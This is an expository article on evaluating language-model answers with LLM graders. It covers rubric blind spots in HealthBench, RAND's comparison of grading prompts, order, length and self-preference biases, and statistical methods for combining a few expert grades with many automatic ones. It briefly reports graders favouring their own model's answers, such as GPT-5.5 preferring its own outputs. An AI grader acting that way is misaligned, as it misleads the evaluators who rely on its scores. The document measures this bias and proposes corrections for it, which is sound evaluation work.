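To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes-or-no decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time. These rates give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of just under 0.4.

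*Macro F1* measures the grader's success. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that physicians marked as met and one for those they marked as not met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. A grader that answered "met" at random 77% of the time would score 0.50, since its two F1 scores would be 0.77 and 0.23.

A smaller, open model does about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran Google's Gemma-4-31B on the same data and got 0.698. Scoring each physician against the others in the same way gave 0.672, so the model agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. A grader can do well on this test by making fewer careless mistakes than a tired person, so the higher score doesn't make the model a better doctor.

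The physicians were also about equally strict. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, whereas the psychiatrists differed widely on a five-point scale. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation left out information that a doctor would need, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluators can therefore improve agreement a little by writing fuller conversations, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

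The test covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, such as whether a reply refers an emergency to a doctor, but most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. A grader may treat the two kinds differently. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, and that the difference between the two graders depended on the type of criterion. Its researchers concluded that no single correction could make the two graders' scores comparable, and they compared models only on scores from the same grader.

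### Errors that no criterion mentions

A reply to the warfarin question could meet all three positive criteria but recommend ten times the safe dose of the other painkiller. A grader who applied the rubric correctly would still give it a score of 1, because none of the four criteria mentions the dose.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. Another model then introduced one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions of each answer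 with the benchmark's own rubric.

The most common result was a tie. The researchers summarised the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with ties counting half, so a rubric that ignored the errors completely would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599. If *w* is the share of pairs that the original won and *l* the share that the flawed version won, then

*w* − *l* = 2 × 0.599 − 1 = 0.198

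The share of pairs in which the original beat the version with the planted error was therefore only about 20 percentage points higher than the share in which it lost. Results on HealthBench Professional were close to chance, probably in part because its questions in this sample had about two criteria each, compared with more than 11 for HealthBench.

A better grader would not solve this. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 as graders, a tie was still the most common result. The result depended on whether a criterion mentioned the fact that had changed. Rubrics often caught a reply that told someone with chest pain to wait, because a physician writing the criteria would expect that mistake. They rarely caught a wrong dose or blood pressure target, because there are too many wrong numbers to list. The clinical reviewers nevertheless agreed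 strongly that those errors could change treatment.

The researchers also tried two remedies. First, they added criteria for each type of error. This caught 91% of the invented studies in one sample, but the grader also flagged many real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Second, they searched the web for each claim in an answer. In 380 pairs that the rubric had tied, the search flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may be real errors, because nobody had checked that the originals were correct, but a hospital would have to investigate them all.

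The planted errors show that a rubric can miss serious mistakes, but not how often this happens in practice, since a real model may rarely make the kinds of error that rubrics miss. A high score on HealthBench is good evidence that a model covers what physicians thought to ask for, but much weaker evidence that its answers are safe.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

An evaluator with a rubric must still decide how to give it to the grader. Dev and colleagues compared five ways to do this in their April 2026 RAND study.

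- **Single rubric:** the grader gets the question, the answer and the whole rubric in one prompt, and returns a score.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric, adding a role for the grader to play, detailed rules and examples of difficult cases.
- **List of items:** the grader checks one item at a time, in separate calls, and a program adds up the points.
- **Criteria decomposition:** OpenAI's o4-mini splits a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights.
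- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice examples.

The researchers tested these on four sets of answers that people had already graded. The first had 235 persuasive essays by school pupils, marked from 1 to 6. The second, BioTAQ, had 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of one to 22 items. In the third, TwistDNA, AI agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software, and biologists marked the attempts from 0 to 6. The fourth, HarmBench, recorded whether language models had complied with harmful requests. Five models served as graders: Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both the full-size and "mini" versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

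Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale:

error = average of |grader's score − experts' score| ÷ length of the scale

An error of 0.038 on the seven-level DNA scale, for example, is 0.038 × 6, or about a quarter of a point. These were the errors with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
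|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric was best or tied for best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and answer set. Some of the leads were too small to matter. On the biology answers, for instance, the differences between GPT-4.1's four results could easily be due to chance. But the single rubric rarely failed as badly as the elaborate methods sometimes did.

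Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation failed because the program tuned its prompts on artificial examples, which GPT-4.1 wrote to deserve particular scores and o4-mini checked. Real answers were probably different. The detailed results suggest a simpler fault, that the prompts led different models to give nearly every answer the same grade. On the DNA orders, four of the five graders had the same error with the optimised prompt, 0.188. On the harmful requests, four of the five had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten rubric. Such similar errors would be unlikely otherwise. If so, the study shows that an elaborate prompt can break without anyone noticing, but it is weaker evidence of how well a working one would do. Comparing the grader's scores with even a few dozen expert grades would expose a fault this large.

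### What RAND's cost figures cover

The researchers also paid people to grade two of the four sets and gave them the same rubric as the model. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory university biology each graded the 48 biology answers.

| | One person | GPT-4.1, single rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | 5 hours, $300 | 10 seconds, $0.19 |
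| 48 biology answers | 4 hours, $240 | 16 seconds, $0.16 |

Grading the essays by machine was about 1,500 times cheaper and 1,800 times faster than having the assistants grade them. The assistants earned $60 an hour, well above what online workers get. At the $16 an hour that RAND estimates for a crowd-work platform, a person would still cost about 420 times as much as the model.

On the essays, GPT-4.1's grades were also about three percentage points closer to the experts' grades than the research assistants' were. On the biology answers they were 1.5 points closer, a difference that was not statistically significant. RAND calculated that, with so few graders, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points on the essays and 8 points on the biology answers. So the model may have been noticeably better or worse than the assistants at grading biology.

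None of these people were experts in what they graded. The study compares how closely a model and amateurs match expert grades, but it doesn't report how closely one expert would have matched another. It therefore can't show whether the model could replace an expert. RAND makes the narrower recommendation of using LLM graders to replace or support nonexpert graders.

The $0.19 also leaves out the cost of the expert grades that showed the grader could be trusted. If an evaluator pays an expert $500 to grade 47 essays for that purpose and needs no other grades, the model saves nothing. If there are 10,000 more essays to grade, the model can grade them for about $40, while the expert would charge over $100,000. The model graders date from mid-2025 or earlier and included no reasoning models, so a current model might handle a complicated rubric better.

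### When separate criteria help

In RAND's tests, splitting a rubric into parts usually made grading worse, yet HealthBench grades every criterion separately. The two differ in who wrote the criteria and whether the criteria were specific to one question, which partly explains the contrast.

In RAND's decomposition, a language model divided a general scale for all essays, or for all harmful requests, into parts that were just as general, so the grader gained no new information about any particular answer. HealthBench's physicians wrote most of their criteria for individual conversations, and those criteria contain medical facts that the grader might otherwise have lacked or failed to check. Farrow and colleagues found that question-specific criteria were better than generic ones at telling original answers from flawed ones, 0.61 to 0.54. On a separate set of hard examples, removing the criteria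 that checked specific facts raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%.

Writing a checklist for each question isn't enough if a model has to infer what matters. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked LLM graders to find medical answers that left out something important. A model wrote a checklist for each of 108 questions on mental health and pregnancy, using physicians' checklists for similar questions as examples. Graders with those checklists scored 0.50 or 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The best grader did slightly better with a general five-point scale, scoring 0.56.

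| Criteria | Who wrote them | Specific to one question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's decomposition | A language model | No | Similar or worse than a single rubric for nearly every grader |
| RAND's biology lists | Biologists | Yes | Better with small models, slightly worse with large ones |
| DeLucia and colleagues' checklists | A language model | Yes | No better than chance |
| HealthBench | Physicians | Mostly | Graders apply the shared criteria about as consistently as physicians do |

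The biology lists isolate the effect of separate calls, because the grader was given the same expert-written items whether it checked them together or one by one. Checking them one by one cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. The changes for the other models were small enough to be due to chance. Dev and colleagues think small models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

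People also seem to judge specific items more consistently than broad ones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors played the same patient in ten medical scenarios, and the researchers checked whether doctors and AI systems ranked in the same order with both actors. The order was moderately to highly stable with rubrics written for each case, but much less stable for some broad ratings, such as how clearly the doctor explained things.

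The two projects also measured success differently. RAND compared the grader's total with the grade experts had given to the whole answer. An essay's grade isn't a simple sum of its parts, so even accurate verdicts on the parts can add up to the wrong total. For harmful requests, the right score is often at one end of the scale, because the model either refused or complied, but a weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall in the middle.

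HealthBench was not tested this way. Its score is defined as the sum of the criteria, and OpenAI checked the grader's verdicts on individual criteria. The grader could pass that check perfectly even if physicians who read two complete answers preferred the one with the lower total. RAND's result is therefore not a reason to merge HealthBench's criteria into one general prompt. HealthBench's success with separate criteria also does not prove that its totals match expert opinion.

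### Order, length and self-preference

LLM graders have biases that have nothing to do with the rubric. Three are especially well known.

*Order bias* is a grader's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a grader picks answer A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average, 60%, is a fairer estimate of A's win rate, and the order shifts the result by ten points either way. Evaluators usually randomise the order so that no system always gets the better position. This keeps order bias from skewing the averages, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a model scored research papers in groups of five, and a paper's position still affected its score after the researchers shuffled the groups.

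*Length bias* is a tendency to favour the longer of two equally good answers. DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found it in early LLM graders, and a later one that used question-specific rubrics and found no sign of it. A rubric may help because filler doesn't meet any criteria. Farrow and colleagues mention a 2026 test on HealthBench in which reversing the meaning of sentences changed scores a lot, while irrelevant additions changed them far less. But if padding barely lowers a score, the grading does nothing to encourage brevity. A model can list as many precautions as possible and get points for those in the rubric, and the patient then has to find the important one.

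*Self-preference bias* is a tendency to favour answers from the grader's own model or a closely related one. A high score for its own answers is not enough to prove it, because those answers may be better. An evaluator needs expert grades for comparison:

self-preference = (grader − experts, on its own answers) − (grader − experts, on other answers)

If a language model grader gives its own answers 8.0 and other answers 7.2, while experts give them 7.0 and 6.8, the grader overrates its own answers by 1.0 point and the others by 0.4. Its self-preference is the difference, 0.6 points. The 0.4 points it adds to all answers are general leniency, which doesn't affect the ranking.

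Bias towards models from the grader's own developer is a concern for HealthBench because its grader comes from OpenAI, whose models it often grades. An overall agreement figure can't rule out this bias, because a grader could agree with physicians on 75% of the criteria for each of two companies' models but err mostly in favour of one company and against the other.

Hiding the systems' names helps only partly, because style can reveal which system wrote an answer. *ReviewerToo* (2025), a project on AI reviews of scientific papers, removed the names, standardised the formatting and randomised the order. It also told the grader not to guess who had written a review. Human checkers disagreed with the grader in fewer than 3% of cases. That is reassuring for paper reviews, but an evaluator can't standardise the formatting of a slide deck when formatting is part of what the client pays for.

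### Comparisons with specialists

LLM graders agree well with specialists when they have something definite to compare an answer with, and less well when they must also work out what a good answer is. Much of the evidence fits this pattern, though it can look contradictory.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) gave their grader an expert's reference answer and had it score 100 other answers from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's teaching points they covered. Its score matched the expert's exactly for 55% of the answers and was within one point for 92%, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. These figures are probably a little too high, since the researchers used the same 100 answers to improve the grader's prompt.

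*RECITE* (2026) had GPT-4o and ten experts judge revised eligibility criteria, the rules that decide who may join a study. When they scored the revisions from 0 to 4, the model's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 among the experts themselves. When they only had to accept or reject a revision, kappa fell to 0.29, with a large margin of error.

In the German study *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, students in economics and medicine wrote 631 responses. For 91 of 103 criteria, the researchers could replace one of the human raters with a language model without lowering the group's agreement. They got this result with the best of 523 combinations of prompt and settings across 15 models. Some combinations will do well by luck, so an evaluator who picked one in advance should expect worse results. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other on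 some criteria, which makes their level of agreement easy for a model to match.

Results were worse where specialists had to use broader judgement. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field. The LLM grader agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Guessing would give 50%, so the figures corrected for chance are about 0.36 and 0.28. The uncorrected rates are close to the 66% for OpenAI's automatic grader on GDPval.

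*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, August 2025) reported even weaker agreement on 67 essays from an Italian master's course in psychology. Students proposed a way to improve people's well-being, and teachers gave each proposal a total score out of 30 based on its coherence, originality, feasibility and relevance. Five models graded each essay three times with the same rubric.

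| Grader | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 26.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 29.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 26.8 | 0.6 |
| Mistral | 25.6 | 0.8 |

DeepSeek's average was within half a point of the teachers', but its scores barely correlated with theirs. An evaluator who looked only at averages would have chosen it as the most accurate grader. All five models gave nearly every essay about the same mark, so small random changes reordered the essays from one run to the next.

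The teachers' marks are a doubtful standard. Two of them assessed the essays, but nobody recorded who gave which score, so it is unknown how closely they agreed. Most of the essays also got high marks, which leaves little variation for any grader to match.

The models in these two studies are old, but DeLucia and colleagues found similar problems with GPT-5 mini. To catch 90% of the incomplete medical answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers, so the grader would have saved them almost no work. Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of a warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who used the model's feedback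 to correct the answer would have left out the warning the clinician considered essential.

### What GDPval-AA measures

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, replaces the expert graders with a language model and leaves the professional's work out of the comparison. A GDPval score compares a model with a professional, but the meaning of a GDPval-AA rating depends on which other models were included and which model graded them. If every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same.

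Much of the protection against bias comes from the grader's instructions. *WorkFactory* (2026), a project that trains AI agents for office work, prints the prompt it used for its own GDPval-AA ratings. The prompt hides the systems' names and tells the grader to ignore the order of the two submissions and not to guess who made them. The grader must inspect each submission separately before comparing them, treat missing or corrupt files as serious failures, and not accept a submission's claim to be correct as proof. These rules are sensible, but a grader told to ignore style may still be influenced by it. The version of GDPval-AA that Brand and Burnham described used Gemini 3 Pro as its grader, so self-preference is a concern whenever a Gemini model competes.

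The published margins of error don't show whether experts would agree with the grader. *WorkFactory* rates its best model at 1612, with a 95% interval from 1594 to 1631, and its second-best at 1565, with an interval from 1539 to 1589. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, so the intervals show only that the grader would probably prefer the first model on another set of similar tasks too.

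As with overlap metrics, the ranking is most at risk when the grader's errors favour one system. Suppose experts would prefer system X to system Y in 45% of comparisons. If the grader reverses 20% of the experts' verdicts at random, X's apparent win rate is

0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 47%

The gap shrinks, but Y still leads. Now suppose the grader likes X's style, and reverses only 10% of the verdicts for X but 30% of those for Y. X's apparent win rate is then

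0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 57%

X now leads by about 49 Elo points, although experts prefer Y. The gap between *WorkFactory*'s two best models is 47 points. Nothing suggests that this gap is false, but readers could not tell from the ratings alone if it were.

Using language models in place of expert graders is still reasonable for many purposes. *WorkFactory*'s best model is rated 637 points above Qwen3.6-27B, so it should win about 97% of their comparisons, and only an extraordinary bias could produce a lead that large. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is much better than the last one can get an answer the same day. The ratings are least trustworthy when models with different styles are rated closely, and they can't show whether an employer would accept the work.

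Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among its additional tests, outside the company's main index. The index still relies partly on LLM graders. One of its tests requires an answer to meet every criterion in a rubric, and another gives zero to any code change that fails an essential check, which at least stops good presentation from making up for a serious fault. Readers could judge GDPval-AA's close rankings much better if experts graded a sample of the same comparisons. The sample would need enough comparisons from each system to show which systems the LLM grader's mistakes favour.

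## Combining a few human grades with many automatic ones

A sample of expert grades can show which systems an LLM grader overrates, and can also correct the grader's average. Suppose an LLM grader compares systems X and Y on 5,000 questions and picks X in 57% of them. Experts then judge a random 200 of the same comparisons. On those 200, the grader picks X 60% of the time and the experts pick X 47% of the time. The grader overrates X by 13 points in the sample, so the evaluator subtracts 13 from 57 and estimates that experts would pick X in 44% of all 5,000 comparisons.

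If *a* is an answer's automatic grade and *h* its human grade, the general rule is

corrected estimate = average of *a* over all answers + average of (*h* − *a*) over the random sample

### Why the grader's bias cancels

Let *A* be the average automatic grade over all answers and *H* the average grade experts would give if they graded them all. In a random sample, the expected gap between human and automatic grades is *H* − *A*. The expected value of the corrected estimate is therefore *A* + (*H* − *A*) = *H*, however far *A* is from *H*. If the automatic grader added ten points to every answer, *A* would rise by ten and the gap would fall by ten, so the expected estimate would stay the same.

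Statisticians have long used this idea, called *control variates*, to reduce noise in simulations. *Prediction-powered inference*, a framework from 2023, applies it to predictions from machine-learning models.

Rearranging the terms shows where the gain comes from. In the example, the estimate equals 47 − (60 − 57) = 44. The grader's own verdicts show that the 200 comparisons happened to be slightly kinder to X than the full 5,000, and the correction removes that piece of luck. But if the grader tracks the experts only loosely, subtracting all three points is too much. Evaluators therefore give the adjustment a weight, λ:

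estimate = average *h* in the sample − λ × (average *a* in the sample − average *a* overall)

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. In practice, evaluators calculate λ from the same sample of human grades, which adds a small bias that shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

### How many human grades it saves

With unlimited automatic grades, the only noise left comes from the *n* human-graded answers. If σₕ and σₐ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of grade and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

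(σₕ² − 2λρσₕσₐ + λ²σₐ²) / *n*

This variance is smallest when λ = ρσₕ/σₐ, where it equals σₕ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. Human grades alone would give a variance of σₕ²/*n*, so the correction achieves the same precision with a fraction ρ² fewer human grades.

| Correlation ρ | Human grades needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

The weight λ matters most when the automatic grader is poor. If both kinds of grade have the same spread and λ stays at 1, the variance is 2(1 − ρ)σₕ²/*n*, which is higher than the variance from the human grades alone whenever ρ is below 0.5.

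The grader in the example could be the one from the previous section, which favoured X's style when X's true win rate was 45%. That grader's correlation with the experts is 0.60, so the best weight is about 0.6 and the estimate becomes 47 − 0.6 × 3 = 45.2%. Although this grader puts the wrong system first, using it can reduce the number of expert judgments needed by over a third.

Bias can be just as poor a guide to usefulness with real graders. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), a study of AI-written coursework, also compared seven LLM graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, marked out of 100. The last column is ρ².

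| Grader | Average gap from teaching assistants | Correlation | Grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 | 21% |

Opus's raw marks would have failed much of the class and should not be used. But its ranking of the projects was closer to the teaching assistants', and a correction removes the 41 points. With so few projects, the estimated savings are imprecise, and the saving for Opus could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

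### Noise in the human grades

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) were probably the first to apply control variates to generated text, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected 10,000 judgments from online workers on news summaries and on answers to search questions, then combined them with BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics. This reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%.

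Weak metrics were one reason. For one question-answering system, ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgments of individual answers. Some reference answers were also wrong. For example, the reference answer for when a pregnant woman can feel the fetus move was 37 to 41 weeks, so two systems that gave the same wrong answer got perfect ROUGE-L scores.

The other reason was disagreement among the workers. Let *R* be the reliability of a single human grade, and let *r* be the correlation between the automatic score and the average of very many human grades. Chaganty and colleagues' formula then reduces to

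share of human grades saved = *R* × *r*²

For the search questions, *R* was about 0.5, so even a perfect metric could have saved only about half the judgments. The same limit applies to experts. The three psychiatrists' single scores for mental health replies had a reliability of 0.27, so an automatic grader that perfectly predicted the profession's average view would save at most about 27% of such scores.

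Better instructions for graders can therefore save as much as a better metric. When workers corrected the summaries instead of rating their overall quality, *R* rose from 0.50 to about 0.74. But each corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating. The corrections also measured how many words a summary needed changed, which is slightly different from how good it is.

### The factor-of-two limit

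LLM graders are far better than ROUGE, but evaluators most want help with the newest models, which may be better than the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for this case. They assume that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the grader also returns one of two verdicts, and that experts check a random sample. Let *b* be the share of answers the tested model gets right and *g* the share of verdicts on which the grader matches the experts. Then

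if 0.5 ≤ *g* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

They also proved that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate in this setting. So if the automatic grader errs at least as often as the model it is grading, automatic grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed, no matter how many automatic grades the evaluator collects.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the automatic grader agrees with the experts on 900 of the 1,000 verdicts. The grader then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. How much the grader helps depends on which answers it misgrades.

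| The grader's 100 mistakes | Expert grades saved |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers and catches every wrong one | 44% |
| It rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 20% |
| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0% |

The grader in the last row accepts every answer, so its verdicts carry no information, yet it agrees with the experts 90% of the time. A high agreement rate is therefore not evidence that an automatic grader saves on expert grading.

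The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to ten times the data. A physician's rubric or an expert's reference answer can give a grader that kind of advantage, which is a good reason to pay for one. Dorner and colleagues also extended the result to graders that report a probability instead of a verdict. Using probabilities helped somewhat in their tests, but the limit of two still held when the tested model was stronger than the grader.

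The theorem's condition often fails for pairwise comparisons. If two systems are evenly matched, *b* is 0.5, so any grader better than chance has a higher *g*. The saving still depends on ρ², and if the grader also splits its verdicts evenly, ρ = 2*g* − 1. The grader must then agree with experts about 85% of the time to save half the expert judgments.

### Savings on expert-graded tests

MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with votes from experts, provides a direct test. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on about 85% of these votes. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for each of six models. The saving was close to a factor of two for some models but below two for all of them.

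Agreement on professional work has usually been lower. The LLM grader that agreed with dietitians 68% of the time would reduce the number of judgments needed from them by about 13%. It agreed with psychologists 64% of the time, which would reduce the number needed from them by about 8%. At the 66% agreement that OpenAI reported for GDPval, the reduction would be about 10%, ignoring ties.

Even that assumes an unlimited supply of answers with automatic grades. If experts grade *n* answers and another *N* have only automatic grades, the saving is

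ρ² × *N* / (*n* + *N*)

When experts have graded every answer, *N* is zero and the automatic grades add nothing. OpenAI has 1,100 GDPval tasks beyond the 220 that experts graded, which would preserve 83% of the possible saving. The saving would then be roughly 8%, or $16,000 of the $198,000 it costs to grade one model at $100 an hour.

Ordinary users' votes give similar results. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used a standard automatic grader to estimate win rates between chatbots with up to 12.2% fewer human votes. After they trained the grader on existing votes about other models, the saving rose to as much as 24.8%. An evaluator can predict the saving from a small pilot, but only roughly. If 50 human grades have a correlation of 0.5 with the automatic ones, the true saving could be anywhere from about 7% to 47%.

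Comparing two systems on the same questions is harder for an automatic grader, because it must predict which answer is better on each question and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this on six sets of translations. Averaged over many metrics, the correlation with human grades was 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two systems. A correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the human grades. The best metrics saved much more than BLEU, and using the same source texts for both systems still helped, because it also removed noise from the human grades.

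In the same study, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals from an LLM-based metric alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when the human sample is small, and they offer a permutation test for such cases.

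Raising the automatic grader's correlation with the human grades from 0.5 to 0.7 nearly doubles the saving. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes one attempt at a better grader, PrecepTron, which its developers trained on physicians' scores from several studies and which can adapt to a new panel from a handful of examples. The choice among general models also matters. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the average rank correlation with clinical specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly preferred its own answers. Those figures describe rankings, so they can't go into the formula, which needs the correlation across single answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a medical grader against physicians separately for each criterion. Scores also need to be corrected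 separately for each criterion, because a grader may match physicians well on completeness and badly on safety.

### Sending only doubtful answers to experts

It seems wasteful to have experts check answers that are easy to grade automatically. *CHiLLER* (2026), a system for grading students' short answers, sends teachers the answers whose automatic grades are least certain. In a test on 180 answers, teachers needed to review only 16.1% of them to catch 75% of the large grading errors.

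Having experts grade only the answers on which an automatic grader has low confidence is a poor way to estimate an average score, because those answers aren't typical. Suppose the grader has low confidence on 200 of 1,000 answers and overrates them by 2 points on average, while it overrates the other 800 by 0.5. Its overall bias is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. If the evaluator subtracts the 2 points found by the experts from the overall average, the result is 1.2 points too low. If the evaluator corrects only the 200 scores and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is 0.4 points too high.

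Two checks of automatic graders show that measured accuracy can depend heavily on which replies people check. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the main grader matched human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies, but on only 86.7% of 60 replies where a simpler program had disagreed with it. For *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people reviewed a random sample and some cases the researchers had picked as difficult. One reviewer agreed with the automatic grader on 92.9% of the random sample and 86.6% of the full set. Difficult cases are useful for finding faults, but the lower figures would greatly exaggerate each grader's overall error rate.

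An evaluator can favour doubtful answers without this error by giving every answer a known chance of selection and weighting each gap by one divided by that chance. In the example, experts might grade 60 of the 200 doubtful answers and 80 of the 800 others. Each doubtful answer then stands for 3.3 answers and each of the others for ten, and the expected correction is

(60 × 3.3 × 2 + 80 × 10 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.8

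If the gaps have a standard deviation of 3 among the doubtful answers and 1 among the rest, this division of labour needs about a third fewer expert grades than a simple random sample. Dividing the answers into groups can also get around the factor-of-two limit, because the automatic grader may make fewer mistakes than the tested model within some groups. But when Dorner and colleagues tried this on the strongest models, adding automatic grades still rarely cut the number of expert grades needed with the same grouping by more than half. Most correction methods assume that the evaluator decides in advance how to choose the answers that experts grade. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), newer methods allow this rule to change as grades come in.

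The 80 confident cases are worth grading by hand because they are the only way to find the errors the automatic grader makes with high confidence. For example, a grader whose rubric never mentions doses could be entirely confident in its wrong grade for an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose.

### Graders in stages

Another way to save expert time is to start with the cheapest check and pass on only the answers that fail it. Zheng and Hsu (2026) did this in *Grading the Grader* for an AI agent that answered 153 data-analysis questions that had numerical answers. A program first looked for a number within 2% of the answer key. If it found none, GPT-4o-mini read the agent's full output and picked out the intended answer, which had to be within 3% of the key. A person then read the record of every task.

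The person marked 72 answers as correct. The program alone accepted 62 of these (86%), and the two automatic stages together accepted 70 (97%). Neither accepted any of the 81 wrong answers. The program's failures were often trivial, as when the agent clearly reported the correct probability, 0.61, but the program picked up a 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places.

Much of the success came from making the answers easier to grade. When the agent gave no clear number, the researchers' software prompted it for a single one. Without those prompts, the two automatic stages would have found only 35% of the correct answers.

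A person who trusted every acceptance and read only the rejections would have read 83 records to find two more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose, since it would raise the overall score only from 45.8% (70 correct) to 47.1% (72 correct). This design would also miss any answer that an early stage wrongly accepted. Finding no false acceptances among 70 is still compatible with a rate of about 4%, so an evaluator should also send a random sample of the accepted answers to a person.

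These questions had numerical answer keys, so open-ended answers would be a much harder test of the method. The single reviewer could also see the automatic grades during the first pass. Zheng and Hsu recommend checking any automatic grader against human labels on a representative sample and publishing the results of that check with the scores.

### Errors in the expert grades

Every correction assumes that the human grades are right. If the people in the sample overrate confident answers by a point, the corrected estimate will be a point too high, and grading more answers will make it more precise without removing the error. Online workers missed most of the factual errors in authoritative-sounding answers, so correcting an LLM grader towards their judgments could make it worse. It may be better to treat the workers' grades as the cheap, biased ones and correct them with grades from a few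 specialists. The mathematics is the same, and Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to crowd workers too.

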